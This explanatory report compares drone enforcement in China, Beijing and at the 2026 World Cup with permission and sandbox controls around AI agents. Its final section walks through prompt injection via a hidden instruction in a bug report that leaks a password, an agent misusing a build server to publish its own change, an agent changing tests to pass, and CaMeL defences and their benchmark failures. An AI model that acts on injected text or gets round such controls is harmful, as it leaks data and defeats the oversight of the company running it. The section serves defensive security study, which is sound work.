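Before each take-off, an activated drone must check its identification equipment and stay on the ground if the equipment has failed, as American drones with built-in Remote ID must. If the equipment fails in the air, the drone must respond automatically, for example by hovering, returning or landing. It must also store at least 120 hours of identification data that the owner cannot delete. These requirements make tampering harder, because disabling the transmitter should also ground the drone, as long as the software that makes the check is intact.

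The drone sends its data in two ways at once. It broadcasts over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to any suitable device nearby, and it reports over a network, which the FAA decided not to require. Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025) says that reporting starts when the drone is switched on and that updates must be no more than a second apart. The data include the controller's location, according to *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China* (2026), a paper China presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. A fixed receiver can pick up the broadcast from more than 3 kilometres away in good conditions, but the authorities don't need a receiver nearby to get the network report.

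### What changes when a registry blocks flight

In China, the manufacturer is supposed to stop an unregistered drone before its first flight, so police do not have to notice the drone and find its pilot, as they do in the United States. The regulator can concentrate on manufacturers, which are much easier to find and inspect than millions of owners. By July 2026, more than 150 Chinese manufacturers had complied with the identification standard. Manufacturers also cannot lawfully drop the activation lock the way DJI dropped its voluntary geofence in the United States.

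The lock should work best on buyers who don't know they have to register, because they will find out when the drone won't start. It should also make the registry more complete, which helps police later. China requires even the owners of the lightest drones to register, so a missing record there is better evidence that something is wrong than in the United States, where it may only mean that a hobbyist's drone is very light.

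But the lock checks only whether the owner has registered the drone, not where the drone is going or who is holding the controller, and a registered owner can lend it to someone else. The 2023 regulations restrict location in other ways. Most small drones must be able to keep within permitted airspace, for instance with a geofence, and pilots must update the geofence data before flying. Flights near airports and other sensitive sites, or above 120 metres, need approval from air traffic authorities.

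### Home-built aircraft, older drones and altered software

Someone who builds a small drone at home does not need an airworthiness licence, but the drone must meet the mandatory standards. Because the builder is also the manufacturer, they have to install the lock that is meant to restrain them, and a builder who leaves it out can fly until somebody notices.

The rules take full effect for older drones over several years. Owners have 12 months from 1 May 2026 to meet the new registration requirements, according to Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025). Manufacturers had 12 months from the standards' publication on 31 October 2025 to fit existing models with identification modules, which weigh less than 35 grams. From 1 May 2029, every drone covered by the identification standard must comply fully before it flies. Meanwhile, drones made before 2024 that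 cannot report automatically to the national platform need approval to fly.

These are legal deadlines, and an old drone without an activation lock will still take off if its owner ignores them. The registry remains an advisory limit for that drone unless the manufacturer adds a lock through a software update.

Altered software is a harder problem because it can affect new drones as well. The 2023 regulations require owners who change a drone's speed, height limit or ability to be tracked to record the change on the national platform, but an owner who made the change to escape tracking has no reason to report it. Anderson's second condition, that a check must be tamper-proof, is again hard to meet because the lock runs on a machine the owner possesses.

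Some pilots had bypassed factory limits before the standards took effect. The newspaper 齐鲁晚报 (Qilu Evening News, 2025) reported a blogger's account of drones flying as high as 8,000 metres near the southern city of Zhongshan. On the day of one illegal flight, nearly 100 airline flights passed through a surrounding circle 10 kilometres across. The blogger said that the pilots forged DJI height permits in case anyone reported them, and that permits with different dates had the same tracking code. DJI replied that every genuine code is unique. An activation lock would not stop pilots like these if they had registered their drones, but a working network report would show the authorities how high the drones were flying.

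### The penalties

The 2023 regulations set these penalties:

| Violation | Ordinary penalty | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an unregistered drone | Order to correct and a fine of up to 200 yuan | 2,000 to 20,000 yuan in serious cases |
| Flying a small drone in controlled airspace without approval | Order to stop and a fine of up to 500 yuan | Confiscation and 1,000 to 10,000 yuan in serious cases |
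| Changing a drone's performance without updating the platform | Order to correct | 2,000 to 20,000 yuan if the owner refuses |
| Making drones without the required unique product codes | Confiscation of illegal income and 30,000 to 300,000 yuan | Suspension of business if the manufacturer refuses to correct it |

The ordinary fine for flying unregistered is only about $30. Beijing's police penalty guidelines, 北京市公安局's *北京市无人驾驶航空器飞行管理行政处罚裁量基准*, put the offence in the lower of two categories of harm. Such a small fine would deter few people by itself, so enforcement depends mostly on the activation lock. A revised public security law, in force since 1 January 2026, also allows police to impose fines and detention for unauthorised flights, according to Cheng in *China's tighter drone rules usher in industry adjustment period*.

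### Costs, and the results so far

The authorities justify the rule partly by the volume of drone traffic. Drones in China flew more than 45.3 million hours in 2025, and the registry had grown to 3.28 million aircraft. In a paper for ICAO, China argues that too little surveillance of so much traffic would endanger people and facilities on the ground. Liang Feng, a drone industry expert, told Qilu Evening News that police had struggled to punish illegal flights because they could not trace the pilots. Liang believes the standards would let police identify the person responsible.

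That traceability reduces privacy. The broadcast is unencrypted, so people nearby can see where the pilot is standing, and the network report gives the authorities a continuous record of the flight. The American court that upheld Remote ID relied partly on the FAA having no plans to store the broadcasts. China's network requirement, by contrast, is designed to send the authorities the same kind of information on every flight.

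Professional pilots have lost work too. One, speaking under a pseudonym, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that demand had fallen sharply because corporate clients, worried about breaking the rules, were avoiding freelancers. The pilot also complained that the official airspace map allowed flights near some airports but restricted them in remote wilderness. This is only one person's account, but it describes a plausible burden on people who travel for work and face different local rules.

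Small manufacturers have to pay for identification modules, activation locks and the systems that support them. Larger companies can afford these more easily, and many DJI products already supported remote identification. The standards may therefore strengthen DJI's position in a market it already dominates, and make the system depend even more on one company's software.

It is too early to say whether the rule has reduced illegal flights. The Ministry of Public Security ran a six-month campaign from December 2025 against high-altitude flights, intrusions near airports and the unlocking of drone software. In July 2026, an official said the campaign had effectively curbed illegal flights that disrupted aviation, according to the Qianlong news report *公安部：严打无人机“黑飞”乱象，推动“一登二查三申请”合规飞行* (千龙网, 2026). The official gave no counts. Most of the campaign took place before 1 May, so any improvement may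 have come from policing rather than the rule. The authorities do not appear to have published national figures on violations since that date, and many older drones will not have to comply fully until 2029.

### Beijing's ban on private drones

In August 2025, before the standards took effect, Beijing's city government declared the whole municipality restricted airspace, where every drone flight needed approval from air traffic authorities (People's Government of Beijing Municipality, *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'*, 2025).

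In March 2026, Beijing's legislature passed a regulation that took effect on 1 May, the same day as the national standards. It banned the sale and rental of drones, the first such ban in a Chinese city according to Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026). City News Service's *Beijing to Ban Drone Sales, Tighten Airspace Control* explains that the regulation also banned new storage sites and required existing ones to be outside the Sixth Ring Road, one of the city's outer motorways. The storage rules covered sites such as warehouses and fleet depots, not hobbyists' homes, according to DroneLife (2026). Existing owners could keep their drones if they registered them and the authorities verified the details. The authorities finished the verification on 31 July.

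Six weeks later, the city announced that private owners could not keep their drones after all. Beijing police set out the revised rules in *多人违规携无人机进京被查处，北京警方发布重要提示* (凤凰网, 2026), a state television report carried by the Phoenix news site. Since 15 November, the regulation has prohibited:

- flying drones in Beijing
- possessing or storing drones or their core components there
- transporting or carrying them into the city
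- selling or renting them to people or organisations in the city

The police quoted the transport rule in Article 3 and said it applies even to people passing through Beijing. The police must confiscate the drone or components, and may fine an individual 500 to 5,000 yuan and an organisation 5,000 to 50,000 yuan.

China Daily's *Beijing tightens citywide drone restrictions* (2026) reports exceptions for organisations involved in work such as counterterrorism, emergency rescue, teaching, research and manufacturing. Private owners had until 15 November to take their drones out of the city, post them out free of charge, sell them to approved companies or hand them in for recycling. Those who sold or recycled them could receive a subsidy of 100 to 3,000 yuan per drone.

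### What the ban says about the technical limits

By August, the authorities had verified the details of Beijing's registered drones, and no one could lawfully fly a drone outdoors there without approval. The decision to remove drones from people's homes as well suggests that officials did not want to rely on registration, tracking and the flight ban alone to keep them on the ground.

It also covers cases that the national standards handle badly. A ban on core components can apply to home-built drones, which have no outside manufacturer to install a lock. A police officer who finds a drone in a car can confiscate it before anyone flies it, without having to work out whether the drone is old or has altered software.

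Still, the ban is weak evidence that the standards had failed. Lawmakers passed the restrictions on sale and storage in March, before the standards came into force, so they could not have been reacting to the results. Unmanned Airspace's *Beijing bans recreational, commercial drone use without special permissions* quotes the legislative official Xiong Jinghua as saying then that Beijing, as the capital, "faces more challenges in low-altitude airspace safety". The city is home to China's top leaders, and officials there may refuse to accept even a very small risk of an attack, so a lock that stops nearly every illegal flight could be enough for most cities but not for Beijing.

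An aircraft accident may also have influenced the decision. In June, a small plane crashed into Beijing's tallest skyscraper, killing the pilot and injuring 13 other people. The crash raised fears about airspace safety, according to the Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026). Neither the drone standards nor a ban on drones would have stopped a piloted plane, but the crash could have made officials less willing to tolerate any aircraft they did not control.

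Beijing's unusual security concerns explain its ban on drone ownership better than a nationwide loss of confidence in the standards would, though officials have not published the assessment behind the ban. Beijing is the only Chinese city with such a ban, according to TechSpot's *Beijing now bans owning and storing drones* (2026). Under the same national standards, Shanghai has allowed small drones to fly without prior application over about 46% of its urban area since February, according to Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026).

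The ban is hard to enforce because police have to find the drones. In the ban's first 11 days, police caught three people who had driven into Beijing with drones despite knowing the rules. At another checkpoint, they caught two more who had hidden several drones, hoping to get past the inspection. Police have not said how many drones they think are still in the city.

Registration may also become harder to enforce elsewhere. Drone owners in Beijing gave the authorities their names and the details of their drones on the understanding that they could keep the drones, but within months they had to give them up. An owner in another city who expects a similar ban now has a reason not to register an older drone.

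## Detection and seizure at the 2026 World Cup

The American authorities who protected the 2026 men's football World Cup had to find banned drones one at a time, as Beijing's police do. From 11 June to 19 July, 11 US cities hosted 78 matches. The FAA banned drones around the venues with temporary flight restrictions, which are advisory limits. For this event, the government also stationed teams at the venues to detect drones and find the people flying them. The tournament shows what enforcement can achieve with plenty of money, trained staff and more than a year of preparation.

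### The restrictions and the penalties

On match days, the FAA barred aircraft without air traffic control authorisation from flying within 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) of each stadium, up to 3,000 feet. At fan events, it banned drones within 1 nautical mile, up to 1,000 feet. It also restricted flights around team hotels and training sites. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) puts the total at nearly 250 restrictions.

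Each stadium zone covered about 37 square miles, so a pilot could break the rule far from the crowd. AVweb's *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Texas charged a man who allegedly flew an unregistered drone about two miles from the Dallas stadium. Another man faced charges for flying too close to a World Cup event in Houston while trying to film a church, according to Skores's *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (2026).

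The FBI warned that offenders could lose their drone, pay a fine of up to $100,000 and spend up to a year in prison (Winthrop Transcript, *FBI Boston Warns Drone Operators of Temporary Flight Restrictions*, 2026). The FAA had also recently launched DETER, a programme to identify and penalise offenders faster.

### Who could legally stop a drone

Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone, and they could not meet the demand. According to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and DHS for help with drones 121,000 times since 2018. The agencies provided it 77 times, or less than once for every 1,500 requests.

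Congress then passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which lets trained state and local officers bring drones down too. But the rules on training and equipment took effect only on 1 July, nearly three weeks into the tournament. As a stopgap, about 60 local officers took a two-week FBI course in Alabama and worked as temporary federal officers under federal supervision. The FBI was in command in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and branches of DHS covered the other eight cities.

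Detecting drones also raises legal questions, because some detectors read the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department did not clarify until December 2026 which detection methods police could use without violating surveillance laws. The approved ways of disabling a drone remained limited.

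### How the teams stopped a flight

Officials estimated that they had about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide how to respond. The Miami Herald's *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites* describes how radio sensors used a drone's signals to identify its model and take-off point. Most often, a ground team then went to the pilot, who was usually very surprised, and issued a citation. The FBI declined to explain in detail how it located pilots, though Remote ID would have been one way.

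If a drone came too close to a stadium, agents could take control of it. Equipment such as the Sentrycs system reads the drone's control link and lands the drone in a chosen spot. This had advantages over jamming, which could disrupt other radio signals in a crowded stadium and would not control where the drone came down. Agents also had a system from Fortem that catches a drone in a tethered net and tows it away, whereas shooting it down could have dropped debris on spectators.

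Taking control of a drone is a blocking limit. It avoids the main weakness of DJI's geofence because the equipment belongs to the authorities, so a pilot cannot take it apart or replace its software. But this method doesn't meet Anderson's condition that the check must always run, because it protects only the places where officers have set up the equipment. It also works only if the drone has a control link to take over. Officers would need a net or some other method against a drone that follows a stored route without one.

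The equipment worked better in some places than in others. DHS had warned in May that uncoordinated systems could interfere with each other and leave gaps. Kansas City avoided some of these problems by giving 17 agencies the same live map, so officers could tell a police drone or an Amazon delivery drone from an intruder. Philadelphia and New York struggled to get their equipment ready in time because federal grants arrived late, according to The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026).

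### What the 44% measures

The authorities detected about 1,600 drones and seized more than 700 across the 11 cities. The number detected is slightly uncertain, given as more than 1,600 in the subheading of Putman's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026) and nearly 1,600 in The Drone Girl. The seizure total covers both DHS and the FBI, according to the White House's *Federal Success Stories & Metrics* (2026). It includes 59 drones seized in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (2026).

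The 44% obtained by dividing 700 by 1,600 is not the share of intruders that the authorities stopped, partly because the two totals may not cover the same places and dates. The percentage varied widely in partial counts published during the tournament. AVweb has DHS figures for the first six days, and Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026) has early FBI figures for Kansas City. DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) gives national totals from the start of July.

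| Places and dates | Detected | Seized | Share seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight venues, 11–16 June | 145 | 39 | 27% |
| Kansas City, early in the tournament | 22 | 16 | 73% |
| All 11 cities, to early July | 1,139 | more than 500 | about 44% |
| All 11 cities, near the end | about 1,600 | more than 700 | about 44% |

The DHS count left out Miami, Los Angeles and New Jersey, according to Front Office Sports' *Authorities Seize Hundreds of Drones Near World Cup Stadiums* (2026). The agencies' numbers also differed in Atlanta, where DHS reported 36 incursions and 11 seizures for those six days, while an FBI task force reported 21 seizures at about the same time. Officers seized either 31% or 58% of the drones, depending on which count is right for that period.

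It is also unclear what counts as a detection, because different reports describe the drones as flying near the venues, trying to enter the restricted zones or flying inside them. Some drones near a stadium were there lawfully, including those of broadcasters and the police. If the total includes any of these, the authorities seized more than 44% of the unauthorized drones.

By early July, officials said they had also "mitigated" more than 300 drones without force, but they did not explain how, or how many of those drones were among the 500 seized. The share of detected drones that had been seized or mitigated was therefore between about 44%, if all of the mitigated drones were also seized, and about 70%, if none were.

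Counting undetected drones would lower the share seized, but nobody knows how many there were. If the detectors missed another 400 drones, the authorities seized 35% of the total. The missed drones may also have been the most dangerous, because a pilot who wants to avoid detection can choose a drone that emits little or no radio signal.

### How many intruders were hostile

The FBI does not appear to have published how many of the pilots were careless and how many were hostile. Law enforcement sources told the Miami Herald in the first week that the pilots cited so far were hobbyists who did not seem to intend harm. In July, CSIS wrote that "very few" of the pilots behind the first 500 seizures were malicious. Officials quoted by DroneDJ suggested that most incursions came from recreational or commercial pilots who had not checked for restrictions or had underestimated how strictly the authorities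 would enforce them.

Ana Healander, whose company Airspace Link supplied the shared map in Kansas City, also told The Drone Girl that high-risk flights were "a small slice of the total". The company benefits from this view because it sells software for telling harmless drones from dangerous ones, but the police accounts are consistent with it.

These accounts describe the pilots whom officers found, and careless pilots are easier to find. Someone filming a church from the street has no reason to hide, while an attacker might launch from a concealed place and leave. Hostile pilots could therefore have made up a larger share of those who escaped. Still, the tournament ended without a major incident, so any hostile pilots who escaped caused no serious harm.

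Even a very small share of hostile pilots matters when one attack could kill many people. If 1% of the 700 pilots had been hostile, that would have been seven people, and officers could not have known which seven when the drones first appeared. The authorities therefore treated every unauthorised drone as a potential threat, which meant spending most of their effort on people who had made a mistake.

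The most serious drone plot reported that month allegedly targeted a cage-fighting event at the White House, not the World Cup. Prosecutors charged five men with planning to use explosive-carrying drones there. According to the Miami Herald, the FBI learned of the alleged plot four days before the event because one suspect's mother reported her son's behaviour, not through drone detectors. One of the men has denied any involvement.

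The Transportation Department said that the authorities had seized the drones before they could disrupt the tournament. That probably overstates what the seizures prevented, since most of the pilots had no plan to disrupt anything. The seizures still reduced danger, because a careless pilot can crash a drone into a crowd. But with so few hostile pilots, the tournament was a weak test of whether the teams could have stopped a hostile pilot who had prepared for them.

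McNabb (2026) argues in *After 700 Drone Seizures, What Did the FIFA World Cup Really Prove?* that better communication, for example at hotel check-in and through manufacturer alerts, could reduce the number of drones officers have to chase. The authorities had already publicised the restrictions widely, but hundreds of pilots flew anyway. If DJI's geofence had still been active and up to date, it might have stopped many of these flights, leaving officers far fewer harmless drones to investigate.

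### Enforcement on an ordinary day

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the seizures proved the government "can actually identify the users" of drones in closed airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*). That is true where teams are already waiting beside a stadium, but most closed airspace has no such team.

The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports across the country. That rate would produce at least 130 reports in 39 days, which is less than a tenth of the number of drones detected around World Cup sites over the same length of time. The difference is probably due more to the use of detectors than to the amount of drone traffic, since the A50 study suggests that most drone flights near airports go unreported.

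After a report comes in, an FAA inspector has to prove who was flying. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) describes how hard this was before Remote ID. Inspectors at 11 FAA district offices told GAO that they struggled to get key information for their investigations. Their most useful evidence generally came from state and local police, who could reach the scene while the pilot was still there.

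But the police often did not know what the FAA needed. Nine of the 11 law enforcement organisations and representatives GAO met said that officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what information to share. About half of the inspectors regularly contacted local police to explain this, while the others had made only limited efforts. The country has tens of thousands of police agencies, so briefing them one by one is slow.

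The FAA also knew little about whether its approach was working. It had not fully analysed its data for trends, partly because drone cases were hard to pick out in its records. GAO recommended better training for inspectors, clearer communication with police and better data. GAO later marked all three recommendations as implemented, based on steps the FAA had taken by 2020, such as webinars and weekly data reviews. GAO's 2024 review of Remote ID showed that those steps had not solved the problem with the police.

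Offenders can pay far less than the maximum fine of $100,000. The pilot who flew over the Georgia baseball stadium in 2025, for example, paid $500. Enforcement teams at the World Cup relied on seizing drones on the spot, a smaller but much quicker penalty than the maximum fine. The drones seized in Los Angeles were worth from a few hundred dollars to several thousand. A good chance of losing a $1,000 drone the same day may deter a hobbyist more than a remote chance of a huge fine.

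This kind of enforcement is expensive. The federal government gave host states and the Washington area $250 million for counter-drone work before the tournament, or as much as $357,000 for each drone seized. That figure overstates the cost because the equipment will outlast the tournament and may have deterred other pilots, but it also leaves out the cost of the federal agents. McNabb doubts that every stadium or concert venue could expect similar resources. The grants run until September 2028 and do not cover upkeep after that, so some cities may let the capability lapse.

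Large restrictions also burden lawful pilots. In a comment on McNabb's article, a reader from the Dallas area complained that some zones covered sites that never hosted a match or practice, and that pilots had no way to ask the organisers for permission. This is one person's account, but the same problem could become more common because the FAA has proposed letting operators of power plants and other critical infrastructure apply for drone restrictions over their sites.

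### Zones that pilots could not see

On 16 January 2026, the FAA imposed a restriction whose location pilots could not look up, unlike those at the World Cup. It banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of certain federal facilities and "mobile assets", including DHS vehicle convoys. According to 404 Media's *FAA Scraps Civil and Criminal Penalties for Flying Drones Near ICE Vehicles*, a 2025 version had covered the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. The January notice added DHS's immigration agencies when one of them, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was beginning operations in Minneapolis.

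ICE agents often drive unmarked cars. A closed zone of about one square mile moved with each car, and no public map showed where it was. If an unmarked car drove at 30 miles an hour towards a drone hovering lawfully over a street, the flight would become illegal once the car came within 3,000 feet, about 68 seconds before the car was directly below. The pilot would have done nothing differently, but could face criminal charges, a civil fine or the loss of their FAA licence. The government could also destroy the drone if it judged the drone to be a credible threat. The notice was due to last until October 2027.

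The FAA increased the risk later that month by changing its enforcement policy. DroneXL (2026) reported that inspectors lost their discretion over airspace violations and had to refer qualifying cases to the agency's lawyers. Inspectors could therefore no longer drop such a case even if they believed that the pilot could not have known about a car.

Publishing the cars' positions would have let pilots comply, but it would also have revealed where the agents were. In its notice, the FAA acknowledged that setting specific restrictions for every moving asset might not be feasible. It advised people who needed to fly for urgent public reasons to arrange this with the agencies in advance. That was little help to pilots who did not know a federal car was nearby. They could be sure of complying only if they stopped flying anywhere the cars might be.

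Rob Levine, a photojournalist in Minneapolis who uses drones to cover protests, challenged the notice in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit on 16 March. His lawyers argued in *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (Clary and Marshall, 2026) that the notice was arbitrary, exceeded the FAA's powers, was too vague to satisfy due process and, when applied to news gathering, violated the First Amendment. On 10 April, they asked the court for temporary relief while the case continued, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Levine v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026). In the motion, they described the zones as a "flotilla of invisible, moving bubbles".

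The FAA withdrew the notice five days later, before the court ruled. The replacement notice dropped the 3,000-foot distance and the civil and criminal penalties, and advised pilots to avoid flying near the vehicles. But it added the Justice Department to the protected agencies. The FAA (2026) also warned that the government could still seize or destroy a drone it considered a credible threat.

Autonomy Global's *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge* (2026) objected that pilots still had no way to know whether they were near a protected vehicle. The FAA replaced this version too, a day after issuing it. According to AMA's *National Security NOTAM 6/3366* (2026), a post by the model aircraft association, the next notice set no specific distance and left out moving vehicles. If that reading is right, the FAA removed the moving zones within three months of creating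 them.

Levine withdrew the request for temporary relief but planned to oppose any claim that the FAA's change had made the case moot. Clary said in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Journalist's lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles* (2026) that the agency's "arbitrary back-and-forth" was itself the problem. In September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined other organisations in asking the court to strike down the original restriction. *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction* (Cope, 2026) explains their argument that the restriction had violated the right to record law enforcement. A ruling against the FAA would make it harder for the agency to restore the moving zones.

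## Permissions and sandboxes around AI agents

The counter-drone teams at the World Cup had to find a pilot or take over a drone in the air, because the drones belonged to someone else. A company that uses an AI agent usually controls the computer the agent works on, or rents it from a supplier that does, so it can block many forbidden actions without having to catch anyone.

The way these agents work makes them easier to limit from the outside. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a language model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results so the model can plan the next step. The scaffold adds tools such as memory or a web browser. Because a language model alone only produces output,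 nothing happens until other software acts on it, and that software can check the action first.

An instruction such as "do not publish anything" works only if the model follows it, so it depends on the model's values and is not an external check.

### An agent that may propose but not publish

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in software it keeps in a private repository, a store that records every version of every file. The company lets the agent read the code and propose changes, called pull requests, but doesn't let it merge them into the official version that customers receive.

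The company gives the agent only the access it needs for this job, a principle security engineers call least privilege. The company has to apply this in several places because no single component handles every kind of action.

| Forbidden step | What refuses it | What that component trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a developer's personal files | The sandbox, which contains only a copy of the repository | A correct list of shared folders and an operating system without exploitable flaws |
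| Merging a change into the official version | The repository server, because the agent's credential covers only reading and proposing | The credential's settings |
| Using the same credential next week | The repository server, because the credential expired after an hour | An accurate clock, and no way for the agent to renew the credential |
| Calling a "publish" tool | The harness, because the tool is not on its list | Each listed tool doing only what its description promises |
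| Sending code to an unknown website | A network filter with a short list of allowed addresses | The services at those addresses |
| Spending more than $20 on a task | The model supplier's billing system | An up-to-date meter |
| Merging a change that nobody has reviewed | The repository server, which waits for a person's approval | The reviewer's attention |

The narrow credential does most to prevent publishing. The server that checks it runs on a different machine, so the agent cannot alter the check even if it bypasses the harness and contacts the server directly. Anderson's tamper-proof condition is therefore much easier to meet here than it was for DJI's geofence, which ran on the pilot's own drone.

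The list of tools restricts the agent less than it seems to. A bug-fixing agent has to run tests, and if it can also write them, it can run almost any program inside the sandbox. Even if the agent has no "publish" tool, such a program could try to contact the server. The list still prevents some mistakes, but the sandbox and the credential have to stop everything else.

A spending cap limits how long a runaway agent can continue. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $20 would pay for 1.5 million input tokens (short pieces of text) and 200,000 output tokens. If the agent spends $2 a minute and the meter updates every ten minutes, the agent could exceed the cap by up to $20. The cap does little to prevent a harmful change that costs a few cents to write.

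### What human approval adds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull-request reviews and sandboxing among the "blocking interventions" around the company's own models, separately from monitoring that takes place afterwards. A review requirement is blocking only if the server prevents unreviewed changes from being merged; an instruction to staff to review changes is advisory. The server also has to cancel an approval when the agent edits the proposal, or the agent could get one version approved and merge another.

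Human approval of agents' proposals depends on reviewers having time to read them. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each proposal can handle 48 in an eight-hour day. If a group of agents produces 200 a day, the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is that the work grows beyond what the people overseeing it can handle.

Software is one of the better fields for this kind of oversight because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified person has to assess the work. Automated tests can therefore do some of the checking for the person who reviews the bug fixes, provided that the agent cannot change all the tests to suit its proposal. But language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and may fail at a task they have done before, so a few weeks of good results are a poor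 reason to drop the review.

If a bad change gets through, the company can try to undo it. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which reverse an agent's actions, and "oversight layers", which let a person intervene. They point out that both are useful straight away, even if few other organisations adopt them. A repository makes rollback easy because it keeps the old versions. But restoring the old code will not make a leaked password secret again, or repair the computers of customers who installed the faulty version.

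### The confused deputy

All these checks concern what the agent may do, so they can still let through an action that the agent takes for the wrong person. Computer scientists call this the confused-deputy problem, in which someone without the authority to do something gets a program that legitimately has that authority to do it for them.

A shared program might have permission to write to a company's billing file so that it can record usage. If a customer without access to that file asks the program to save results under the file's name, the program could overwrite the bills. The operating system would allow this because the program has permission to write there.

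Language models are especially prone to this because their instructions and their data both arrive as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose the bug-fixing agent is also allowed to answer bug reports on a public page. A stranger submits a report with a hidden instruction to copy a configuration file, including a database password, into the answer. The agent is allowed to read that file and post answers, so the sandbox, the credential and the list of addresses all permit the leak. The stranger does not need to steal or forge an identity, unlike a smuggler who copies another drone's Remote ID.

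*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on defending company systems, gives a similar example. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

The agent can also be the one that misleads a deputy. Many companies have a build server that automatically tests each proposed change. If that server also holds the credential for publishing releases and runs whatever build instructions the proposal contains, the agent could include instructions that publish its change, without holding the credential itself. The company can prevent this by testing proposals on a machine without the credential, and supplying the credential only after a person approves the change.

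In the case of the public bug reports, the crude remedy is to let the agent either read private files or post public answers in a given session, but not both. That would stop the leak, but it would also prevent a good deal of useful work.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 as an attempt at a more precise remedy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes it as combining two ideas. One is Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, which keeps the part of the system that plans and acts away from untrusted material. The other, from older security research, is to track where each piece of information came from and where it may go.

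Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix the newest bug and reply to the person who reported it. A planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but not the bug report. It writes a short program that reads the report, finds the name of the faulty file, opens the file, drafts a fix, proposes it and replies with a summary. A quarantined model reads the report and extracts the file's name, but it cannot call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

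The stranger's hidden instruction now reaches only the quarantined model, not the planning model, so it cannot add a step to the program. It can still affect the data. For example, the quarantined model might return the name of the configuration file instead of the faulty one, and the program would then open the configuration file and summarise its contents for the public.

To prevent this, the interpreter tags every value with its origin and permitted uses. Anything the program computes from a private file is tagged private too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function, on the tagged values. Here the policy might allow private values in a proposal but not in a public answer, so the interpreter would refuse to post the password. The interpreter does a similar job to Anderson's reference monitor, but its decisions depend on the history of the data as well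 as the identity of the program.

The same policy would also block a harmless answer that quoted one line of private code. The company could ask a person to approve such exceptions, which would cause more interruptions, or write a more detailed policy, which might leave a gap.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, so a company can use it with a model whose internals the company cannot inspect. But CaMeL relies on the planning model to write a program that serves the user. If that model itself aimed to leak the file, it could write the leak into the program, and only the policies could block it. CaMeL mainly defends against outsiders who mislead an agent, and is weaker against an agent whose own plan is harmful.

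### Security and lost work

Researchers usually test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks include managing email, booking travel and using online banking.

CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful injections. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces one to the benchmark's scoring. The agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the scoring software counted the attacker's text as a successful attack. In the other, a user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, so the attacker only had to change the document. CaMeL's designers had excluded this case from the attacks they meant to stop. It is hard to see how any design could separate instructions from data when the user has asked the agent to treat the data as instructions.

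The same paper reran CaMeL with and without its policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on MiMo-v2.5, so separating the two models did very little to stop those attacks. In another failure, when the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave control back to the attacker.

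CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but it completed far fewer tasks. A company that loses most of an agent's useful work will be tempted to switch the policies off, as DJI dropped a geofence that slowed its customers down.

CaMeL loses some performance because its planning model has to write code that handles a tool's result before anyone has seen it, and tool descriptions often leave out the result's format. An ordinary agent can call the tool first and then work out how to read what comes back. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), researchers had to add full descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable performance. They consider this a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools. That seems fair for a repository with a dozen tools, but it seems to underestimate the work for an agent that browses the web.

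Incomplete policies are a harder problem. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. A strict version of CaMeL stopped all of these attacks, but CaMeL with its normal policies let 23.1% succeed, even after the researchers had extended those policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user.

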